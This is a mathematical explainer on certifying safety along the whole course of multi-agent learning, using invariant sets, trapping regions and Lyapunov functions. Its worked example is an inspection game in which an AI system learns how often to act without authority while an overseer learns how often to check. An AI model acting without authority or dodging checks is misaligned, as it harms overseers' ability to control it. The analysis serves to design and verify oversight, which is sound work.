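# Safety along the whole learning path: invariant sets, barrier functions, viability and reachability for interacting learners

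## What it means for a learning process to be safe throughout

In multi-agent learning, several learners change their behaviour at the same time, each in response to rewards that depend on what the others do. The learners could be traffic-light controllers at neighbouring junctions, rival trading programs, or an AI system and the people who check its work. Each learner's changes alter the problem the others face, so the process may never settle. It can cycle through the same behaviours or wander without any visible pattern.

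A safety claim about interacting learners can concern where learning ends or everything that happens along the way. Game theory has mostly supplied claims about the end, using the Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies from which no participant gains by changing alone. Claims about the whole course of learning need other mathematics, mostly from control engineering and dynamical systems theory, which studies how a point moves under a fixed law. The main tools are invariant sets, Lyapunov functions, control barrier functions, viability and reachability. All of them are used to prove that a process stays out of a region designated as forbidden.

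### States, rules and paths

Write down the current strategy of every learner (for a neural network, its parameters) as one long list of numbers. That list is the joint state, a single point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. A learning rule is the formula by which each learner changes its own entries in response to its rewards. Czechowski and Oliehoek (2023), in *Safe Multi-agent Learning via Trapping Regions*, put all the rules into one line:

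z(t+1) = z(t) + γF(z(t))

Here z is the joint state, F collects the changes that all the learners' rules prescribe, and γ is the step size. Applying the formula repeatedly from some z(0) produces a learning path. A point where F equals zero is a resting point. The same paper points out that it need not be a Nash equilibrium, since a rule can stall where a learner could still do better.

The unsafe set is the collection of joint states that must never occur. People choose it, and it is an input to the mathematics. In Czechowski and Oliehoek's traffic example, four junctions learn how to divide green time among directions of traffic. Every direction must always get at least a few seconds of green, so that no car waits forever at a red light, but the junctions need not reach a final setting. The unsafe set therefore contains every joint state in which some direction gets less than the minimum.

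An invariant set is a set that no learning path starting inside it ever leaves. If an invariant set contains all the permitted starts and no unsafe state, then no path from those starts can reach an unsafe state. Conversely, if no path from a permitted start ever reaches an unsafe state, then the set of all states visited by these paths contains every permitted start and no unsafe state. This set is also invariant if the next state depends only on the present one, because a path that starts at a visited state then just continues one of these paths. Under this condition, proving safety throughout is therefore the same task as finding a suitable invariant set. A learner that remembers its history meets the condition only if its memory counts as part of the joint state.

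### Four claims that are easy to confuse

People use quite different facts to justify calling a learning process safe. In the table, U is the unsafe set and z(t) is the joint state at time t.

| Claim | What it asserts | What it still allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe endpoint | z(t) tends to a point outside U | Passing through U on the way |
| Safe average | The long-run average of z(t) lies outside U | Returning to U for ever |
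| Eventual safety | After some time T₀, z(t) is never in U | Any amount of time in U before T₀ |
| Path guarantee | From every permitted start, z(t) is outside U at every moment | Endless cycling outside U |

Some of these imply others. A path that ends at a point well clear of U is also eventually safe and has a safe average. A path guarantee implies eventual safety with T₀ = 0, but not a safe endpoint, because the path may have no endpoint. It does not imply a safe average either. If a ring of safe states surrounds an unsafe disc, a path that goes round the ring forever never touches the disc, but its average lies in the middle of the disc.

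The claim a designer needs depends on the harm. If harm adds up gradually, as wasted electricity does, a bound on the average is appropriate. If a single visit to U can do irreversible damage, only the path guarantee is sufficient. Formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs, has long used this stronger sense of safety. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), a monograph that translates between game theory and reinforcement learning, classes a safety specification as a property of the whole trajectory.

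### An overseer and an AI system

An example with two learners is enough to show how the claims differ. An overseer checks an AI system's work with probability x. The AI system commits a violation, meaning it acts without authority, with probability y. The overseer loses 1 whenever it checks and 5 when a violation goes unchecked. The AI system gains 1 from an unchecked violation and loses 3 from a checked one.

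| | AI violates | AI complies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overseer checks | overseer −1, AI −3 | overseer −1, AI 0 |
| Overseer does not check | overseer −5, AI +1 | overseer 0, AI 0 |

Economists call this structure the inspection game and have used it for decades to model police and offenders. AI researchers have begun to use it for oversight. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) model a "solver" that may give a persuasive wrong answer and an "auditor" that decides whether to look more closely. Their formulas give the present example if the auditor gains 5 from a catch, loses 1 for each audit and loses nothing more for a false alarm, while the solver gains 1 from misbehaving and faces a gap of 4 between reward and punishment. They say a model has an incentive towards a behaviour when the training signal raises the probability of that behaviour,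 whether or not the model reasons about rewards, and that definition is enough here. Other models of oversight set up the game differently. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the AI agent chooses between acting and asking, and the human can step in only if it asks.

Both learners follow the replicator rule, which came out of evolutionary biology. Under it, the probability of an action grows in proportion to that probability and to the amount by which the action's payoff exceeds the learner's current average payoff. Take the overseer. Checking pays −1. Not checking pays −5y, since a violation happens with probability y. The average is −x − 5y(1−x), and checking exceeds it by (1−x)(5y−1). Multiply by x and the rule for the overseer follows. The AI system earns (1−x) − 3x = 1−4x from violating and 0 from complying, so the same steps give the other half:

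dx/dt = x(1−x)(5y−1)
dy/dt = y(1−y)(1−4x)

The factors x(1−x) and y(1−y) slow learning when a learner is almost certain to choose one action. An overseer who never checks gets no experience of checking and so never starts. The rule also requires very little of the learners. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) derives it from imitation, in which individuals copy better-paid peers with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff. For very large groups of equal size, the resulting equations match those above except for a constant factor in speed.

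Suppose the AI system must never violate more often than not, so the unsafe set is every joint state with y above 0.5. Setting both rates of change to zero, with x and y strictly between 0 and 1, gives 5y = 1 and 4x = 1. The equilibrium is therefore x = 0.25, y = 0.2, which is well inside the safe region, so an analyst who checked only the equilibrium would approve the system.

### Exponential weights

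Computers learn in steps, and the step-by-step version of the replicator rule is called exponential weights, or multiplicative weights. At each step, a learner multiplies each action's probability by e^(η × payoff), where η is the learning rate and the payoff is that action's, and then rescales the probabilities so they add up to one. *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) presents the replicator rule as the continuous version of this update.

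With two actions the update is simplest in terms of odds. Let u be the logarithm of x/(1−x), the log-odds of a check, and let w be the logarithm of y/(1−y), the log-odds of a violation. Then one step is

u(t+1) = u(t) + η(5y(t) − 1)
w(t+1) = w(t) + η(1 − 4x(t))

Suppose x is 0.25, y is 0.3 and η is 0.1. The bracket for the overseer is 0.5, so the odds of a check rise by a factor of e^0.05, about 1.05, and x moves to about 0.2595. The bracket for the AI system is zero, so y doesn't change. The overseer now checks slightly more than a quarter of the time, so on the next step the AI system's bracket is negative and y begins to fall. As η shrinks, these steps follow the replicator path more closely.

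### Why the path does not settle

If the two learners start away from the equilibrium, their strategies cycle. When checks are rare, violating is worthwhile, so y rises. Once y passes 0.2, checking becomes worthwhile and x rises. Once x passes 0.25, violating is no longer worthwhile and y falls. When y drops below 0.2, checking is no longer worthwhile and x falls again. Ishikawa and Fontanari prove that in the inspection game each such path is a closed loop around the equilibrium, so it returns exactly to its start. Agarwal and colleagues likewise note that their mixed equilibrium is not in general a stable attractor, and they suggest changing the rewards during training to hold the two models near a desirable point that is not an equilibrium.

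The log-odds coordinates u and w show why nothing pulls the path inwards. In continuous time du/dt = 5y−1, which depends only on w, and dw/dt = 1−4x, which depends only on u. As a small patch of starting points in the (u, w) plane moves, it can shift and shear, but its area stays constant because neither coordinate's rate of change depends on that coordinate itself. An equilibrium that attracted its neighbours would have to shrink a patch around it towards a point, which the constant area rules out.

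This is a special case of a theorem in *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2020). The theorem covers follow the regularised leader, a family of learning rules that includes exponential weights. Under these rules, each learner keeps a running total of what every action would have earned and plays the strategy that maximises that total minus a penalty. In every finite game, the rules preserve volume in the space of running totals, so an equilibrium can be stable and attracting only if it is strict, meaning that every player has exactly one best response. At the oversight equilibrium both players are indifferent between their two actions, so no rule in the family settles there. The theorem applies to continuous time and leaves open whether rules outside the family would do better.

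*Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2026) traces examples of non-convergent learning back to 1964, when Lloyd Shapley found a game with three actions per player where fictitious play (each player responds optimally to the other's past behaviour) spirals away from the only equilibrium and into a six-stage cycle. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Galla and Farmer, 2016) calculates the range of learning parameters in which play converges to a fixed point in games with randomly drawn payoffs and many possible actions. That range shrinks to nothing as the number of players grows. Random games only roughly approximate designed ones, so the result is better evidence about what to expect by default than about any particular system.

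The oversight example is simpler because its joint state has only two dimensions, and a classical theorem about motion in the plane rules out chaos. Every bounded path approaches an equilibrium, a repeating loop, or a ring of equilibria joined by connecting paths. *Poincaré-Bendixson Limit Sets in Multi-Agent Learning* (Czechowski and Piliouras, 2022) extends this result to some larger games in which each player's payoff depends on at most one other player. It also gives an example of a game without that structure, with three players and two actions each, whose learning paths are chaotic.

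### Why the average gives no warning

Since the endpoint claim fails, the average might seem a reasonable substitute. Take one full loop of the oversight example, lasting a time T. The path returns to its start, so the log-odds of a check are the same at the end as at the beginning:

0 = u(T) − u(0) = ∫(5y − 1) dt = 5∫y dt − T

Dividing by 5T gives an average of 1/5 for y over the loop. The same step for w gives 0 = T − 4∫x dt, so the average of x is 1/4. Neither average depends on the size of the loop, and both equal the equilibrium values.

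Andreozzi (2002) had already reported that play in the inspection game oscillates and that its average matches the Nash value. *Time averages, recurrence and transience in the stochastic replicator dynamics* (2009) credits Schuster and colleagues with a more general theorem, which covers paths that are not loops. If a replicator path stays away from the edges of the strategy space, and the game has a single equilibrium that uses every action, the path's time average converges to that equilibrium. Biggar and Papadimitriou point out, however, that under fictitious play, averages converge only along cycles with four stages, like the one in the oversight game. In two-player games with an equilibrium that uses every action, the averages along longer cycles do not converge.

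The violation rate y changes direction exactly when x passes 0.25, so on the loop through x = 0.25, y = 0.3, y peaks at that point. It stays between about 0.12 and 0.3 on this loop and never comes near the unsafe set. On the loop through x = 0.25, y = 0.6, y ranges from below 0.02 to 0.6 and enters the unsafe set once in every round. Both loops have the same equilibrium at their centre and the same averages. An average of 0.2 only limits how long y can be high, since y would have a higher average if it exceeded 0.5 for 40 per cent of a loop. Waiting does not help either, because a repeating path that enters the unsafe set once will enter it again in every round, so eventual safety on such a path is the same as safety at every moment.

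Attempts to improve the system can go wrong for the same reason. If the AI system's loss for a caught violation rises from 3 to 9, the equilibrium rate of checks falls from 0.25 to 0.1, but the equilibrium rate of violations, and so the average, stays at 0.2. Ishikawa and Fontanari call the violation rate's independence of the penalty the central paradox of the inspection game. If both learners start at 0.5, the higher penalty also raises the peak violation rate on the loop from about 0.58 to about 0.82. Ishikawa and Fontanari find the same pattern with their own numbers, with the peak crime rate approaching 1 as the penalty grows.

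Results in online learning theory often bound regret, the gap between what a learner earned and what the best single action would have earned in hindsight. These bounds concern averages, so they do not show whether the learner was safe at every step. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that the average regret of a learner in the follow-the-regularised-leader family shrinks in proportion to 1/t, whatever the other learners do, and they stress that convergent, cycling and chaotic systems can all satisfy equally strong bounds.

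Safety at every moment has to come from an invariant set, which is a set that no path leaves. The safe region, all states with y at most 0.5, is not invariant. At x = 0.1 and y = 0.5, the rule gives dy/dt = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.15, which is positive, so the path leaves the region. The same happens everywhere on the edge y = 0.5 where the overseer checks less than a quarter of the time. Any invariant set that certifies the oversight game must therefore be smaller than the safe region.

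## Checking the boundary of a set that learning should never leave

To check whether a closed set is invariant, it is enough to look at the motion on its boundary, because any path that leaves the set must cross the boundary. Mitio Nagumo proved in 1942 that a closed set is invariant if and only if the motion at every boundary point heads into the set or runs along its edge.

In symbols, let the joint state z move according to dz/dt = f(z), and let S contain all states where some function g is zero or negative. The boundary of S is where g equals zero. The gradient ∇g, the list of g's slopes in each coordinate, points outward there, and Nagumo's condition is

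∇g(z) · f(z) ≤ 0 at every z with g(z) = 0

The left-hand side is the rate at which g changes along the path. For the safe region of the oversight game, g is y − 0.5, so the left-hand side is dy/dt. Because dy/dt is positive on part of the line y = 0.5, the region fails the test.

Several mathematicians later rediscovered the theorem without knowing of Nagumo's work (Ghorbal and Sogokon, 2020, *Characterizing Positively Invariant Sets*). Control engineers made heavy use of it. *Set invariance in control* (Blanchini, 1999) surveys the uses of invariant sets, from constrained control to robustness analysis and optimisation, and cites 178 references.

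### What the condition assumes

If its assumptions fail, the test can pass a set that paths leave. *Characterizing Safety* (2019) lists three conditions that extensions of the theorem usually relax: smoothness of the boundary, the tangency condition, and uniqueness of the path from each starting point.

Uniqueness matters because Nagumo proved slightly less than the version above. His condition ensures that at least one path from each start stays in the set (Reynaud, Maghenem and colleagues, 2025, *Nagumo Theorem For Constrained Differential Inclusions*). Take dx/dt = √|x| and the set containing only zero. The speed at zero is zero, so the condition holds, and a path can stay at zero forever. But x = t²/4 obeys the same equation from the same start and leaves immediately. A standard way to exclude such cases is to require f to be Lipschitz, which means that its values at any two points differ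 by at most a fixed constant L times the distance between the points. The replicator rule meets this requirement, but fictitious play doesn't, because a player's best response can switch abruptly.

The boundary check can fail when the gradient of g is zero on the boundary. For example, the safe region of the oversight game can also be described by g = (y − 0.5)³, which is zero or negative for exactly the same states as before. Its gradient is zero everywhere on the line y = 0.5, so the left-hand side of the inequality is zero whatever the learners do, and every learning rule passes. The check can also fail for sets defined by several inequalities. If the safe set is the intersection of two discs that touch at one point, it contains only that point. Motion along the discs' shared tangent satisfies both inequalities but leaves the set immediately. A box with a nonempty interior doesn't have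 this problem, but at each corner the inequality must hold for every face that meets there.

Motion that runs exactly along the boundary is awkward for a computer to check. Where the first time derivative of g is zero, Ghorbal and Sogokon use the second, and where that is also zero, the third, and so on. If polynomials describe both the rule and the set, a program can use this method to decide whether the set is invariant. The replicator rule of the oversight game is polynomial, so the program could decide whether any region described by polynomials is invariant there, but only for continuous time.

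### Trapping regions

A learner that moves in discrete steps can leave a set even if its update rule points inward at the boundary. For example, a learner with one parameter ψ might follow the rule −4ψ³ with step size 0.001 and need to stay between −30 and 30. At ψ = 30 the rule points inward, but the step has length 108, so the learner lands at −78, outside the region on the other side.

Czechowski and Oliehoek therefore use a definition that includes the step. A closed, bounded set T is a trapping region for the step size γ if

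z + γF(z) lies in the interior of T, for every z in T

No path can leave such a set, because the next state is always inside it. If T is also convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points, then it contains a resting point. This follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which every continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex set into itself sends some point to itself.

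A trapping region is stricter than Nagumo's condition because it rules out motion along the boundary, and this makes the result robust to small errors in F. If the motion points inward everywhere on the boundary of a bounded set, the inward speed has some smallest value m above zero, so an error in F smaller than m can't turn the motion outward. Livesay (2025), in *Nagumo's Theorem for Dubovitskij-Miljutin Tangent Cones*, gives this kind of error as a reason to study invariance, since any model of a real system is an approximation. Under the definition Reynaud and colleagues use, the cones in the title contain the directions that still lead into the interior after any small enough change.

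Checking every point of T would take a lot of computation, but if the steps are small, checking the boundary is enough. F is continuous, so if it points inward on the boundary, it also points inward in a thin layer just inside. A path taking small steps would have to land in this layer before it could leave T, and from there the next step moves it inward.

For a box, the check becomes a list of inequalities. The learning rule must raise each coordinate on the face where that coordinate is lowest and lower it on the face where it is highest. A box in N dimensions has 2N faces, each with one dimension fewer than the box. Czechowski and Oliehoek count this lower dimension as an advantage over methods that evaluate the learning rule throughout a region.

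They also work out how small the steps must be:

γ < m / (L·M)

Here m is the smallest inward speed on any face, M is the largest speed of any coordinate in the box, and L is the Lipschitz constant of F. To see why, take the face where some coordinate is lowest. The rule raises the coordinate there at a speed of at least m, and this speed can drop by at most L per unit of distance from the face, so the coordinate can fall only at states at least m/L away. One step lowers it by at most γM, which is less than m/L, so the state can't reach the face.

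### A two-player game worked by hand

Czechowski and Oliehoek's first example has two learners with one number each, ψ and θ. One learner tries to reduce ψ⁴ + εψθ and the other tries to reduce θ⁴ − εψθ, where ε is a small positive number that sets how strongly they interact. The first wants ψ and θ to have opposite signs and the second wants them to have the same sign, so they chase each other, while the fourth powers penalise large values. The game is a toy model of a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces fake data and another tries to tell it from real data. With gradient descent the steps are

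ψ(t+1) = ψ(t) − γ(4ψ(t)³ + εθ(t))
θ(t+1) = θ(t) − γ(4θ(t)³ − εψ(t))

The box in which θ and ψ both lie between −a and a is a trapping region for small enough steps if and only if ε < 4a². On the face ψ = a, the rule must lower ψ, so 4a³ + εθ must be positive for every θ from −a to a. The worst case is θ = −a, where the expression equals 4a³ − εa = a(4a² − ε), which is positive exactly when ε < 4a². The other three faces give the same condition by symmetry. Czechowski and Oliehoek prove the case a = √ε, but any a > √ε/2 works.

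Their rigorous algorithm works without this algebra. It evaluates the rule at the centre of a face. If the motion there doesn't point inward, the box is not a trapping region and the algorithm stops. If the inward speed at the centre exceeds L times half the diameter of the face, the speed stays above zero on the whole face, and the face passes. Otherwise the algorithm halves the face along its longest side and repeats the test on each half.

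For a = 0.1 and ε = 0.03, L is at most 12a² + ε = 0.15. The face ψ = 0.1 is a line segment of length 0.2. At its centre the inward speed is 0.004, less than the required 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.015, so the algorithm splits the face. After 13 evaluations, it has split the face into seven pieces that all pass. The shortest pieces lie near θ = −0.1, where the inward speed is lowest.

The table compares the condition ε < 4a² with the results Czechowski and Oliehoek report. The last column gives the result of their step-size formula with exact values of m, L and M.

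| a | ε | Smallest inward speed, a(4a² − ε) | Reported result | Reported step bound | Step bound from exact values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.003 | trapping | 4.6 × 10⁻³ | 4.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.002 | trapping | 7.9 × 10⁻³ | 2.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.001 | trapping | 1.7 × 10⁻³ | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0 | trapping | 10⁻¹⁷ | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.001 | not trapping | none | none |
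| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.022 | trapping | 1.9 × 10⁻² | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.012 | trapping | 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.002 | trapping | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | −0.008 | not trapping | none | none |

(The paper prints these boxes with an exponent of 4, although the game has two coordinates.) The algebra agrees with every reported result except the one at a = 0.1 and ε = 0.04. In that case, the inward speed at the corner ψ = 0.1, θ = −0.1 is exactly zero, so the next state is still on the face ψ = 0.1 and the box doesn't meet the definition. In exact arithmetic, the algorithm would keep cutting near this corner forever. Czechowski and Oliehoek acknowledge that this can happen when the motion only touches a face. On a computer, rounding errors eventually decide the sign, and a step bound of 10⁻¹⁷ looks like the result of such an error.

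The box is still invariant at ε = 0.04. In continuous time, ψ has zero speed and negative acceleration at the corner, so the path bends back inside. In discrete time, ψ − 4γψ³ increases with ψ throughout the box as long as the step size γ is at most 1/(12a²). The largest possible next value of ψ therefore comes from the corner and equals a − γa(4a² − ε), which is exactly a when ε = 4a². The same calculation shows that for every ε below 4a² the box is a trapping region at any step size up to 1/(12a²), which is about 8.3 for a = 0.1 and 2.1 for a = 0.2.

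The reported step bounds are correct but hundreds or thousands of times smaller than necessary. Czechowski and Oliehoek computed them from quantities found during the search. These were probably lower limits on the inward speed rather than its true minimum, which would also explain why the bound rises between ε = 0.01 and ε = 0.02 although the margin shrinks. A learning rate chosen from these bounds would make training far slower than safety requires.

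Their supplementary example has the same gap. Two firms in a Cournot duopoly, a model in which each firm chooses how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises, adjust their outputs x₁ and x₂ by gradient ascent on profit. The gradients are 0.5 − 2x₁ − 0.2x₂ and 0.5 − 2x₂ − 0.1x₁. All four inequalities hold for the range with x₁ between 0.15 and 0.3 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3, so starting in this range, neither firm's output ever falls to zero. Czechowski and Oliehoek give a step bound of 0.0025, but any step size γ up to 0.5 is safe. The first firm's new output is a weighted average of x₁ and 0.25 − 0.1x₂, with weights 1 − 2γ and 2γ, and both values lie in the allowed range. The same argument works for the second firm.

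### The claim that no Lyapunov function exists

A Lyapunov function gives each joint state a number that never rises along a learning path. Czechowski and Oliehoek argue that if such a function exists, some equilibrium attracts nearby paths. They prove that the two-player game's only equilibrium, (0, 0), repels nearby paths at every step size, and conclude that nobody can construct a Lyapunov function for the game.

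The conclusion depends on the fixed steps. Let V = ψ² + θ², the squared distance from the equilibrium. In continuous time the interaction terms cancel, because −2εψθ from one learner meets +2εψθ from the other, and what remains is

dV/dt = −8(ψ⁴ + θ⁴)

This is negative everywhere except at the equilibrium. V is a Lyapunov function, and every path approaches (0, 0).

A step of size γ changes V by −8γ(ψ⁴ + θ⁴) + γ²|F|², where |F| is the length of the vector F. Close to the equilibrium, |F|² is about ε²V and the fourth-power term is far smaller, so V grows by a factor of about 1 + ε²γ² per step. For ε = 0.03 and γ = 0.001, the factor is 1 + 9 × 10⁻¹⁰. The proof in the paper gives the factor as 1 + εγ, which looks like a mistake, but the equilibrium repels either way.

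Further out, the shrinking term dominates. If r is the distance from the equilibrium, ψ⁴ + θ⁴ lies between r⁴/2 and r⁴ depending on the direction, so growth and shrinkage balance at some r between 0.35 and 0.5 times ε√γ. The path ends up circling near a ring of about that radius. With the same ε and γ, the radius is about 0.0004, while the box has a half-width of 0.1.

V also yields a path guarantee for the stepwise process. Every step lowers V at radii from slightly above 0.5ε√γ up to the point where the states are so large that overshooting matters. Here the disc of radius 0.0005 is a trapping region 200 times narrower than the box. Czechowski and Oliehoek are right that no function falls all the way to the equilibrium under fixed steps, but a path guarantee only needs a function that falls outside some small region, and in their example a very simple one does.

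Their broader point still holds, since some learning processes cycle even in continuous time. A trapping region can contain such a cycle without anyone having to locate it. This is useful because stable cycles in games with many players are still poorly understood, as Biggar and Papadimitriou write.

### Trying a box on the oversight game

In the oversight game, no box keeps learning inside it. The violation rate y would have to fall everywhere on the box's top edge, which requires the checking rate x to be above 0.25 there. It would also have to rise everywhere on the bottom edge, which requires x to be below 0.25 there. Both edges cover the same range of x, so these conditions can't both hold.

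Other shapes also fail as trapping regions. A trapping region must fit into its own interior after one step, so its area must shrink. In the log-odds coordinates u and w, however, one step of exponential weights multiplies the area of a small patch by 1 + 20η²x(1−x)y(1−y), which is more than one. For small η, different states always move to different states, so separate patches can't overlap after the step and reduce the total area. Regions that touch the edges of the square of strategies fail because a learner that is certain of one action stays certain, so a state on the edge never moves inside.

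A designer can get a trapping region by changing the learning rules. Suppose that at each step, in addition to the payoff term, each learner gives up a fraction η of the distance between its log-odds and a reference value. Take as reference the log-odds at the equilibrium, u* = ln(1/3) for checks and w* = ln(1/4) for violations. The steps become

u(t+1) = (1−η)u(t) + η(u* + 5y(t) − 1)
w(t+1) = (1−η)w(t) + η(w* + 1 − 4x(t))

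The resting point stays at x = 0.25, y = 0.2. The box to check has x from 0.12 to 0.62 and y from 0.05 to 0.5. While the state is in this box, the second bracket of the upper line corresponds to a checking rate between 0.136 and 0.599, and the second bracket of the lower line to a violation rate between 0.054 and 0.296. Each new value is a weighted average of the old one and a value strictly inside the box, so the box is a trapping region for every η with 0 < η ≤ 1. The general step-bound formula would have allowed η only up to about 0.012.

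This guarantee covers learning that starts at x = y = 0.5, from which the original learners reach a violation rate of about 0.58. It requires a pull as strong as the payoffs. At half that strength, no box with its top edge at y = 0.5 passes the boundary check, though some other shape might. The designer has to know the payoffs to put the reference at the equilibrium. Both learners also have to follow the modified rule, which is easier to arrange for an AI system than for a human overseer.

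### Sampling a rule that nobody can write down

All of this assumes a formula for F, but in many applications the learning direction depends on rewards from a simulator or the real world, so there is no formula and no known L. For these cases Czechowski and Oliehoek propose a second algorithm, which evaluates the rule at evenly spaced points on each face and accepts the box if the motion points inward at all of them.

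They tested it on the traffic problem in the open-source simulator SUMO. Four junctions form a rectangle, each 200 metres from its two neighbours. Every junction divides a 60-second cycle between horizontal and vertical traffic, and its strategy is the number of seconds given to horizontal traffic. A car enters every ten seconds on each outer lane, except on the stream between the two northern junctions, where one enters every five seconds. Each trial simulates two hours of traffic. A junction's reward is minus the total time cars spend on the lanes leading to it. The junction estimates the gradient of its reward by shifting its own setting by 0.1 seconds and comparing the rewards.

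Each phase must get at least 20 seconds of green, so every setting must stay between 20 and 40, and the candidate region is the four-dimensional box [20, 40]⁴. The box has eight three-dimensional faces. A grid of five points in each direction gives 125 samples per face and 1,000 in all. The motion pointed inward at every sample. Czechowski and Oliehoek also ran four learning paths of 500 steps from the boundary, with a step size of 10⁻⁶, and all four stayed inside the box.

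The check took about half an hour on 32 processors, while each learning path took about eight hours on one. The check finished sooner because its samples can run in parallel, while the steps of a path can't. It used about 16 processor-hours, twice as much as one path and half as much as all four together. If its conclusion is correct, it covers every starting point in the box for an unlimited number of steps.

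Czechowski and Oliehoek conclude from the samples that every path starting in the box stays there. The samples support this but don't prove it, because however many there are, the motion could turn outward between two grid points unless something limits how quickly F changes. They also give a sufficient condition: the box is a trapping region if L, the bound on how quickly F changes, is less than m*/D, where m* is the smallest inward speed at any sample and D is the greatest distance from any point of a face to its nearest sample. Assuming that the traffic grid runs from edge to edge, its points are five seconds apart and D is about 4.3 seconds. The paper gives neither m* nor L for the simulator. Without L, the formula for the step size can't be applied either, so the choice of 10⁻⁶ rests on experience with a single junction learning alone. Rewards from two hours of simulated traffic plausibly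 vary smoothly enough, but nobody has shown it.

Taking more samples reduces the chance of missing a violation, but the number needed to keep the same spacing grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If the rewards were noisy, a single evaluation could also have the wrong sign.

### Other work on sets that hold learners

Direct sequels to the paper on trapping regions are hard to find, but other work on learning in games also uses invariant sets. *Convergence and Stability of Coupled Belief–Strategy Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games* (Wu, Amin and Ozdaglar, 2022) studies players who don't know their own payoffs and rely on a shared platform, such as a navigation app, that estimates them from past play. A resting point is locally stable if the platform's belief predicts payoffs correctly near that point and the point has a neighbourhood that is invariant under the players' strategy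 updates. Because the beliefs depend on random outcomes, the conclusion is that play starting near the point stays near it with high probability. This is weaker than a path guarantee, and it gives little information about how far away play can safely start.

*The equivalence of dynamic and strategic stability under regularized learning in games* (2023) comes closer to replacing a search over boundaries with a check of the payoffs. A choice of a subset of actions for each player is closed under better replies if, whenever everyone plays within their subsets, no player can gain by switching to an action outside. The paper proves that this holds exactly when the set of all mixed strategies using only the chosen actions is stable and attracting under regularised learning, a family that includes exponential weights. Under exponential weights, play approaches such a set at a geometric rate, so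 the remaining distance shrinks by a roughly constant factor per step.

An analyst can check closure under better replies from the payoff table, without a Lipschitz constant. In the oversight game, however, only the full set of actions passes, because better replies follow the same cycle as the learning paths and bring in all four actions. The theorem then shows only that probabilities stay between 0 and 1. In any game, the theorem can restrict play only by excluding some actions entirely. A requirement such as a violation rate of at most 0.5 limits how often a learner uses an action, so certifying it requires a region with a boundary in the interior of the strategy space.

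## Lyapunov functions, conserved quantities and potentials

A Lyapunov function can supply such a boundary. Since its value V never rises along a learning path, a path that starts where V is 3 stays where V is at most 3. In the terms of the previous section, the set of all states with V at most 3 is invariant. If V is above 3 at every unsafe state, the path never reaches one. This holds whether the path converges, cycles or wanders, and we can show it without computing the path.

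Aleksandr Lyapunov introduced Lyapunov functions in 1892 to prove that an equilibrium is stable. To prove convergence, a Lyapunov function V usually has to fall everywhere except at the equilibrium. A guarantee of safety along the whole path allows V to stay constant, but the designer also has to find the lowest value of V in the unsafe set and show that V is below that value at every permitted start.

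### A constant on every cycle

In the oversight game the log-odds of a check, u, and of a violation, w, follow du/dt = 5y − 1 and dw/dt = 1 − 4x. Multiply the first equation by 1 − 4x and the second by 5y − 1. The right-hand sides are now equal, so

(1 − 4x) du/dt − (5y − 1) dw/dt = 0

Since du/dt is dx/dt divided by x(1−x), and likewise for w and y, the equation becomes

[1/x − 3/(1−x)] dx/dt + [1/y − 4/(1−y)] dy/dt = 0

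The left-hand side is the rate of change of ln x + 3 ln(1−x) + ln y + 4 ln(1−y). This sum is therefore constant along every path, and so is its exponential:

H = x(1−x)³y(1−y)⁴

H is zero on the edges of the square of strategies and reaches its maximum, 0.0086, at the equilibrium. Each loop is a contour line of H around that maximum. Since H is constant along each loop, −H is a Lyapunov function, and the safe starting points are those where H is high.

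For any fixed x, H falls as y rises beyond 0.2, so the largest H in the unsafe set lies on the line y = 0.5. There H equals x(1−x)³/32, which has a maximum of 0.0033 at x = 0.25. Any path that starts with H above 0.0033 stays safe for ever.

| Start | H | Lowest violation rate | Lowest checking rate | Highest violation rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x = 0.5, y = 0.1 | 0.0041 | 0.047 | 0.060 | 0.46 |
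| x = 0.7, y = 0.1 | 0.0012 | 0.012 | 0.016 | 0.63 |

The start with more checking is the unsafe one. Checking 70 per cent of the time pushes violations down to about 1 per cent, so the overseer finds almost nothing and checks less. Its checking rate falls below 2 per cent before violations become common enough to make checking worthwhile again. By then the violation rate is rising fast, and it passes 50 per cent. An analyst who looked only at the first stretch of each path would rank the two starts in the wrong order.

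The test is exact whenever neither learner starts certain of an action. A loop with H below 0.0033 crosses x = 0.25 at some y above 0.5, so every start that fails the test reaches the unsafe set. The certified region is an oval that spans checking rates from 0.046 to 0.59 and touches the line y = 0.5 at a single point.

That precision depends on the payoffs. If the AI system loses L for a caught violation, the exponent 3 in H becomes L. With L = 4, the threshold falls from 0.0033 to 0.0026, but the value of H at x = 0.5, y = 0.1 falls further, to 0.0021. The start that was safe at L = 3 now leads to a peak violation rate of about 0.53. It becomes unsafe when L passes roughly 3.5, so an analyst who estimated the loss as 3 with an error of 20 per cent could certify an unsafe path. H is also constant only in continuous time, since each finite step of exponential weights lowers it a little.

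A small change to the learning rules gives the guarantee some slack. The previous section added a pull that draws each learner's log-odds back towards their equilibrium values u* and w*. In continuous time, with a pull of strength k, the rate of change of ln H becomes

k[(4x − 1)(u − u*) + (5y − 1)(w − w*)]

Both products are positive or zero, because 4x − 1 has the same sign as u − u*, and 5y − 1 has the same sign as w − w*. So for any k above zero, H rises everywhere except at the equilibrium. A pull of k = 0.2 keeps every path inside the oval even if the true loss is 4 instead of 3. The box in the previous section needed k = 1, but it covered the start x = y = 0.5, where H is only 0.0020 and the oval gives no guarantee. The two methods guarantee safety from different starts, and a designer can use both.

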